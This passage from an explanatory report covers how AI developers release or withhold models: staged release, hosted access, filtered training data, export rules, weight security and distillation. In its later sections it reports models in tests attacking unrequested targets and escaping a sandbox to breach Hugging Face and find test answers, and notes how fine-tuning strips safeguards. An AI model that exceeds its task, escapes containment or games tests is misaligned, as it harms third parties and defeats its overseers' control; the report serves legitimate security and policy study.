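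| August | 774 million | A standard agreement for sharing models with researchers, a report on social effects |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detection model, an updated report |

OpenAI released the weights and associated code for the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

OpenAI used the pauses to look for misuse of the model sizes already public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. OpenAI sorted possible attackers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. It found people discussing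 misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

That evidence covers only the two weaker groups because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, state-sponsored hackers don't plan on public forums. Monitoring how people use a small model also shows how they will use a larger one only if misuse grows gradually with model size. If propagandists can't use generated text at all until it reaches a certain quality, monitoring the smaller models would give no warning.

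OpenAI let four research groups study the unreleased sizes of GPT-2, under agreements that took a lot of negotiation. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The three larger sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The nine months therefore ended without an adequate technical defence.

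#### How others rebuilt it

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model specialised in news, in only about two months and announced it in late May. Like OpenAI, the team withheld the weights of its largest model, but it published its training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google. He thought it was more dangerous to keep large models from the people who might build defences.

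In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken roughly 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, and he told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". The secrecy had attracted him because it made the project seem daring. OpenAI's policy director explained the possible misuses to him but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself mattered little but a habit of caution would matter for later systems. Leahy decided not to publish the model. It had turned out much weaker than he thought, but he wrote in *Addendum* that even a poor text generator might help someone create a good one.

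Two master's students at Brown University published their replication of GPT-2 on 22 August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted Grover's training code, reused most of its settings, and rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Grover's code, which came from a team that was also trying to be careful, thus replaced the training code OpenAI had withheld. The students' model scored between OpenAI's two largest models on standard measures. In September, Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose style and subject users could control more easily.

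Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. They had used $500,000 worth of computing on ten attempts, most of it wasted by their own account, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The cost did not stop the students, because Google donated the computing. Companies that profit from replication may well pay for it. Google wanted researchers to train large models on its chips, and Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code for training an even larger model but withheld the weights.

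The barrier has since almost disappeared. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 originally cost $43,000 to train. In January 2026, he could spend about $73 and three hours training a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests (quoted in Willison, 2026).

#### Whether it was worth doing

Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, called GPT-2 good but ordinary research that any of tens of laboratories might produce within a month or two. He asked what withholding it achieved if that was so. He also objected to the publicity, as did the researcher Anima Anandkumar, who accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. The Next Web reported that selected journalists had received the story under embargo, which produced a wave of alarming headlines on the same day.

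OpenAI had already conceded that others could reproduce the result. It said it wanted to limit who did so first and give researchers time to discuss how to publish such work. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was a poor way to begin a serious discussion.

He was largely right about capability. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but most of them did not publish the result. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 both held back their larger models, though AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. Shevlane attributes some of this restraint to companies having press officers, policy staff and internal reviews that can stop a release, while nobody had comparable authority over students.

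He judges the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. OpenAI therefore released its largest weights some weeks after withholding them had stopped delaying anyone. It completed the staged release anyway to give other developers a full example. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse before the last release, and the text was probably not reliable enough to be much use to a propagandist.

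The method also assumes that size is a good measure of danger. Grover wrote more convincing fake news than GPT-2 at a similar size, so a rival who matched OpenAI's release schedule size for size with models like Grover would still have released better tools for the misuse OpenAI feared.

### A paper and a hosted model

In 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 and let approved customers use the model over the internet. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) names this approach and explains why it can work where withholding one file does not. People can copy a trained model, but they can also use it without having a copy, so a developer can provide access to the model without releasing it.

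Shevlane contrasts this with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who were worried about offensive replies. They published the weights but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but they could easily find a replacement online that gave them full use of it. No choice of which files to publish would have let people produce only the harmless replies.

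A host can make finer distinctions, using two kinds of control:

- **Use controls** govern who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could simply turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis.
- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Keeping the weights and training code private is the most basic one.

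The host can also change the rules later. A developer that discovers a dangerous use can block it the same day, whereas OpenAI could only decide whether to release the next size of GPT-2. Shevlane compares hosting to laboratories that make DNA to order, which screen each request and supply customers who don't own the machine.

He also wants hosts to let outside researchers test a model's internal workings remotely, so that some study of the weights remains possible when they are withheld. This requires the developer's cooperation, and researchers can do only what the interface allows. With a downloaded model, they could also try experiments that nobody anticipated.

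Hosting a model has several weaknesses. A detailed paper can help other organisations train their own versions, as happened with GPT-3. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use this service to override a hosted model's safeguards. Rivals can also train their own models on the hosted model's answers. Hosting also gives the developer power over who may use an important technology. Shevlane suggests that somebody else, such as a regulator, could make those decisions while the developer runs the servers.

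### One model with two levels of safeguards

In 2026, developers began to sell the same model in more and less restricted forms. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June it introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote in their system card (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

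OpenAI similarly divided access within one field, cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version OpenAI began to roll out two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

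This arrangement suits a model that is dangerous in one field and useful in many others. The developer doesn't have to deny a translator or an accountant the model because it could harm a computer network. It can also give selected defenders early access to one function, then extend that access to more of them without training anything new. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that it planned such an expansion.

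But the weights behind the restricted version still have all the model's capabilities, so safety depends on filters and on judging customers correctly. Strict filters also block people with good reasons, as Hugging Face's staff found while investigating a break-in at their company.

Vetting customers also doesn't control what the model does for them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters switched off. Astra attacked simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A trusted tester who receives the full version also takes on the risk of unrequested attacks.

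### Weights without the data or the full recipe

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss in August 2025, when it published the weights under a permissive licence but withheld the training data and much of the training recipe. This protects some of the know-how for building the next model, but safety depends almost entirely on how dangerous the published weights are.

Testing an open-weight model as released would not show how dangerous it could become, because users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned its model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at harmful biological and cyber tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that even this version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

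This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but it shows only what one team achieved with mid-2025 methods. Somebody may later find a better training method or connect the model to better tools, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend setting a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models.

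Hardware requirements limit the use of some open models more than their developers do. Commey notes that the larger gpt-oss runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more processors. People without that hardware could still use Kimi K3 if someone with enough hardware hosted it for them, or if someone produced a smaller version.

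Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A developer could use such a gap to watch how people use the model and cancel the release of the weights if something goes wrong, but eleven days is very short for that, given that OpenAI waited about three months between releasing successive sizes of GPT-2.

The Chinese company Z.AI took more steps before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then others got hosted access, and Z.AI released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, give this account but don't say what result would have stopped the release. Without such a condition, a staged release may do little more than set when each group gets access.

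### Weights that never learned the dangerous material

Developers can also remove texts on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the weights they publish contain much less knowledge of it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on data without material relevant to biological weapons. To find that material, they used a list of terms to pick out suspicious documents, then a small language model to classify them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

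The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards had been added after training. Such safeguards can be very fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid methods meant to make a model forget.

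A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for. It also requires knowing which texts produce which abilities, which Tse and colleagues say researchers have not established. The experiment used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of the information removed from its training data, though nobody has shown how much.

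Developers of biological models have used the same idea. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the smallest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. That version has 1.4 billion weights and was trained without viral proteins and some other sequences of concern. The company kept the largest version, which has 98 billion weights, on its servers. The Arc Institute and its partners went further with Evo 2 in 2025. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. This allowed them to publish the weights, the code and even the dataset. They reported that the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses.

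Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences and restored some of its ability to make predictions about them. This seems less surprising than the resistance of the language models. Viral genomes are in public databases, so a specialist can easily supply what the developers removed, while a large collection of text on one narrow danger takes more work to assemble. The protection also hinders virologists, because the published model is least useful for the viruses they most want to understand.

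### Results without the model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical discoveries, written by a model that it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced the publication in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this. A reader with a Lean proof doesn't need to trust OpenAI or know how the model works, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need human referees, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. In most sciences, checking a result means repeating an experiment, so outsiders would benefit more slowly.

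The package leaves out more than any other. Researchers can't ask the model their own questions, and without a list of the problems it failed to solve, they can't tell how reliable it is. OpenAI also chooses the subjects. In some fields, the published answers may be dangerous. Attackers could use a collection of 722 unpatched software flaws without access to the model, for example. OpenAI had published samples without the weights before, when it released outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2 so that others could build detectors.

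### What governments have required

The developers themselves chose the packages described so far. The United States came close to a general rule in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Rule. Along with limits on chips, it would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The rule exempted published weights. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to data centres in many countries but could have posted the same file online for anyone. Export controls generally don't cover published information, and the rule's drafters didn't want to restrict open research, though the exemption looks odd as a way of preventing misuse. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the whole rule.

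Commey describes how American policy has since supported open weights while restricting rivals' supply of chips. These restrictions may slow the training of future models, but they can't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China regulates companies that offer AI services to its public and encourages open models abroad, but its rules give it no way to recall copies that foreigners have downloaded.

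Governments have also acted on individual models, as in the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Such an order can change who uses a hosted model even after launch, but it can restrict little once the developer has published the weights.

An American ban on publishing weights might also be unconstitutional. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a munition. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code was protected speech and that the government's licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger* (2000), another appeals court ruled that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed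 that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

Weights don't fit these cases well. They look more like a machine than an essay, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an author's ideas. But researchers do study and discuss weights, and publishing them is a normal way to communicate a scientific result. Until a court decides how these cases apply to weights, a government that wants to limit a dangerous model will probably find it easier to regulate a hosted service than a publication.

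### Matching the package to the problem

A developer can combine packages, as EvolutionaryScale did by publishing a small, filtered model and hosting a large one. It should base its choice on which actor it is most worried about and what that actor lacks.

| Package | Bottleneck it relies on | Actor it mainly holds back | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models first | Cost and skill of training the larger model | Individuals and small groups, for a few months | Anyone with donated computing; users of a rival's release |
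| Paper and hosted access | The weights | People who cannot train a large model | Organisations that can follow the paper; thieves |
| Two levels of safeguards | Approval to use the riskiest functions | Opportunists | People who defeat the filters or deceive the vetting |
| Weights without data or full recipe | Know-how for the next model | Rival developers | Anyone content to misuse the published model |
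| Weights trained on filtered data | Dangerous knowledge missing from the model | People with little expertise | Specialists who can supply the missing data |
| Results only | The model itself | Nearly everyone outside the company | Anyone who can do harm with the results alone |

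## Protecting withheld weights from theft and leaks

Developers who host a model, sell it with two levels of safeguards, or publish only its results all rely on keeping the weights private. A theft or leak cuts the delay to *L* in the earlier formula, no matter how long training would have taken.

A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make and works exactly like the original. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs to know the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

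A stolen or leaked copy runs without the host's monitoring, bans or later safeguards, and whoever holds it can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. The developer can protect its next model better, and the stolen one gets no updates, so it gradually falls behind. Until then, the harm depends largely on whether the thief shares the file. If a spy agency keeps it to itself, one more actor has the model. If someone posts it online, anyone can get it, including opportunists who could never have stolen it themselves.

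### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes. *Runaway LLaMA* lists the sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta's paper, the 13-billion-weight version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Meta described the release as a step towards "democratizing access" to AI research, but CyberScoop reported that it gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case.

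On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Everyone who downloaded the files through BitTorrent could also pass them on. Somebody then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* described as mocking the application process. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

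Meta trained the largest version for about three weeks on 2,048 specialised processors. At two bytes per weight, the resulting file was about 130 gigabytes, which anyone with a fast connection could download in an evening.

Other people made the leaked models easier to use. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest one on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University turned the same model into a passable chatbot for less than $600 and published their training data and code. Meta sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub, but these had no effect on copies that people already had. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download after accepting a licence.

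Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, had predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). His prediction is hard to check because a spam message does not show which model wrote it. It is much clearer that the leak took away Meta's control over who could use LLaMA, which the company had meant to keep, within a week.

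Meta's approval process checked who the applicants were, but it could not control what they did with the file afterwards. Suppose that each of *n* approved recipients has an independent probability *p* of leaking the weights, on purpose or by carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 recipients and over 99% with 500. Better vetting can lower the risk per recipient, but a developer that distributes copies widely would need it to be extremely low. OpenAI shared the unreleased GPT-2 with only four research groups.

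In a similar leak in January 2024, an unfamiliar model that appeared online turned out to be from the French company Mistral AI. Its chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, as cases in which people irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Apparently, neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers.

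### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the staff, time and maximum budget assumed for a single operation.

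| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced hackers, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
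| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Good encryption, for example, does not stop an employee who is authorized to decrypt the file. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND considers them among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

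The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain than the five-level scale suggests. RAND also expected the leading cyber powers to be capable of more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a developer with a valuable model can't assume that they will lack the capacity to target it.

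In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later proposed a design for running finished models, with strictly separated parts and links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build it now with proven technology. But it would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for data centres followed in 2026.

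### How far developers say they have come

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that AI laboratories do not publicly state which security level they have reached. The speaker said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2, whatever other protections it has installed.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls were mainly meant to stop capable attackers not working for a state. Anthropic's standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company, which makes it roughly equivalent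 to SL3 without the hardest insider cases.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build biological weapons, and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. These are recommendations for models that reach certain abilities, so they don't show what security the company has in place. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers and blocked unapproved outgoing connections.

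These accounts are encouraging but hard to verify. Companies have good reason to give few details, since a full description would help an attacker, but they also benefit from sounding secure. Even Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. On the public evidence, a developer of a frontier model can plausibly claim to stop most criminals, but none of these companies has shown that it could stop a state that makes the theft a priority.

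### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights. A thief looks for the least protected copy, so a forgotten one on a test server can undo the work of securing the main store. RAND therefore wants developers to search their networks for stray copies and to centralise the rest on a few monitored systems. Hosting the model through partners adds copies, because every data centre that runs it needs the weights.

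A developer can also give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or unworkable. This disagreement matters less if staff can do their jobs without direct access to the file. Engineers who test or fine-tune a model need the results but rarely have to read the individual numbers, so the developer can give them a program that accepts a limited set of requests and has no command for copying the weights.

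Even if the weights are stored encrypted, an ordinary computer must decrypt them into its memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can read them there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using processors with a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. A separate system sends the processor the decryption key only after the processor proves that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with large models. It does not help if the approved software has a flaw that releases the weights.

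### Limiting how fast data can leave

Large models have one natural advantage over most secrets, which is that they take time to transmit. If a model has *N* weights, each stored in *b* bytes, and data can leave at *r* bits per second, a complete copy takes

*t* = 8*Nb* / *r* seconds.

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying takes about 93 days.

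| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit/s | At 100 megabits/s | At 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA, 2 bytes per weight | 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 2.9 hours | 12 days |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |

The middle row shows what a thief gains by storing each weight less precisely before sending it, at some cost in quality.

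A strict limit can still allow ordinary use, because text is tiny compared with weights. At about six bytes per word, 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 words per second, enough for several thousand people to read answers as the model writes them. But a service with millions of users would need many such connections, and an intruder who controlled 100 of them could send a different part of the file through each and finish in 22 hours. The developer therefore has to limit the total that leaves all the machines holding the weights, which is harder if the model also produces images or video. RAND's experts were also sharply divided on rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others said they wouldn't work and would severely harm normal service.

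The delay is only useful if someone notices the theft in time. RAND assumes an SL4 attacker has a year, and says advanced intruders typically stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. An intruder who used a tenth of the permitted rate to blend in with normal traffic would need about two and a half years to copy the terabyte, and by then the model would probably be out of date. The limit protects smaller models much less. Even at 1 megabit per second, the smallest LLaMA, at 14 gigabytes, could be copied in 31 hours.

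A limit on outbound network traffic also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since a thumb-sized drive can hold a terabyte. It does not protect copies at a partner's data centre or stop an administrator who has the power to raise it. Rivals can still train on the model's answers, which leave through the permitted channel. The limit also does not protect secrets small enough to email.

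### Keeping the training recipe secret

The training recipe is one of those secrets. RAND considered the weights easier to protect than the architecture, because an engineer can memorize the architecture and many more employees need to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same reasoning to training know-how in general, drawing on a workshop of 20 experts in May 2025.

They found that the most valuable ideas are often among the easiest to leak. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is simple enough to give away in a phone call or at a party. The experts worried most about employees who talk too freely at conferences, staff who take bribes, and former employees. They judged that amateurs could use some routes, including former employees and exposed passwords.

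| | Weights | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a terabyte or more | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Location | A few servers, if the developer is careful | Code, documents, chat messages and people's heads |
| What a thief gains | A working model at once | Help with every later model, given enough data and computing power |
| Main defence | Central storage and limits on copying | Dividing knowledge among separate teams |

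Compartmentalisation limits each employee's knowledge of the recipe to what the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of it to match the levels for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At the third, the company defines formal compartments and monitors what passes between them. By the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and employees face travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Some employees would quit rather than accept these measures, taking their knowledge with them.

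Researchers also make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so strict limits on sharing information slow the work they are meant to protect. OpenAI has accepted some of this slowdown. While it was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to the *Financial Times*.

Some parts of a recipe are hard to leak. A bespoke training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to memorise, and the practical skill of rescuing a failing run is hard to write down. In nuclear weapons design, a lack of such tacit knowledge held back countries that had only documents. But a rival AI developer can get this skill by hiring people who have it. AI researchers change employers often, and California, where many of the largest laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

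A developer can more realistically keep the weights secret than the training recipe. A careful developer has a fair chance of keeping the weights from criminals for as long as the model is worth stealing. The recipe's main ideas will probably reach rivals sooner, through staff or rediscovery. The DAPO team, for example, replaced details missing from DeepSeek's paper within about two months. But the recipe usually leaks in pieces, whereas a developer can lose all the weights in one afternoon to people who could never train a model. That seems a good reason to spend more on protecting the weights than the recipe, even for a company that values the recipe more. A thief can also work out part of the recipe from the weights.

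### What thieves and intruders have taken

In the best-documented break-ins and insider thefts at AI companies, the thieves mostly took know-how. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. *The New York Times*, which revealed the break-in in July 2024, reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

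Starting in 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips, networks and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A limit on outgoing data designed to protect weights would not have slowed him down, because text files like these are so small.

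AI models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of their refusals switched off. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and then entered Hugging Face's production database, where they found solutions to the test. Hugging Face said the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

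Those losses did not include a developer's withheld flagship model, but the case illustrates two risks to weights. OpenAI had isolated the test environment except for one connection, which let the models install software packages through an internal relay. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that relay. A server that holds weights also needs at least one connection so that customers can use the model, and the developer has to defend that connection against flaws it has not yet found. Hugging Face also stores private models for its customers, so stolen credentials there could give a thief access to weights even if their owners have secured their own computers well.

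Public cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. Companies have little reason to announce a theft, and some never discover it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed state theft of a leading model's weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

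## Preventing reconstruction from a model's outputs

Even if nobody steals a developer's weights, a rival can reproduce some of the model's capabilities through distillation, the route labelled *Q* in the earlier formula. The rival's model will resemble the original only in some respects.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer prompts one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on its responses. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the developer can choose prompts that target specific skills. Much distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it.

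The standard method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* is 1 in ordinary use. A higher value makes the unlikely tokens' probabilities larger, so the student can learn more from them. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, training adjusts the student to minimise

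α · (−log *q*(correct token)) + (1 − α) · *T*² · Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The first part, calculated at a temperature of 1, penalises the student for giving the correct token a low probability. The sum on the right measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The weight α sets the balance between the two, and *T*² keeps that balance roughly steady when the temperature changes.

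A student model can learn a lot from a teacher model's output probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 3% of their data. It classified 44.5% of short stretches of sound correctly when trained on ordinary labels, and 57.0% when trained on the teacher's probabilities. A model trained on all the data reached 58.9%.

Customers of a hosted model usually see only text. The student then learns to predict the teacher's text *y*, one token at a time, given the prompt *x*:

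−Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

Ordinary training on another model's text works, but each token carries less information than the model's output probabilities would. Suppose the other model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 6% of the time. Someone who can see the probabilities learns both figures from one query, while someone who sees only the chosen word would need more than 2,000 queries to measure the 6% to within about half a percentage point.

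A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's reasoning traces than from its final answers. The answer to a competition mathematics problem may be a three-digit number, which gives the student almost no information about how to solve the next problem. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and show which approach the teacher tried, where it went wrong and how it checked the result.

### How few examples reasoning took

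Two projects in early 2025 showed how much a student model could gain from another model's reasoning traces. When DeepSeek released R1 that January, it also released six smaller models trained, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning traces. Two weeks later, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar experiment using 1,000 examples, with traces from an experimental Google model that displayed its reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

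| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | About 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% |

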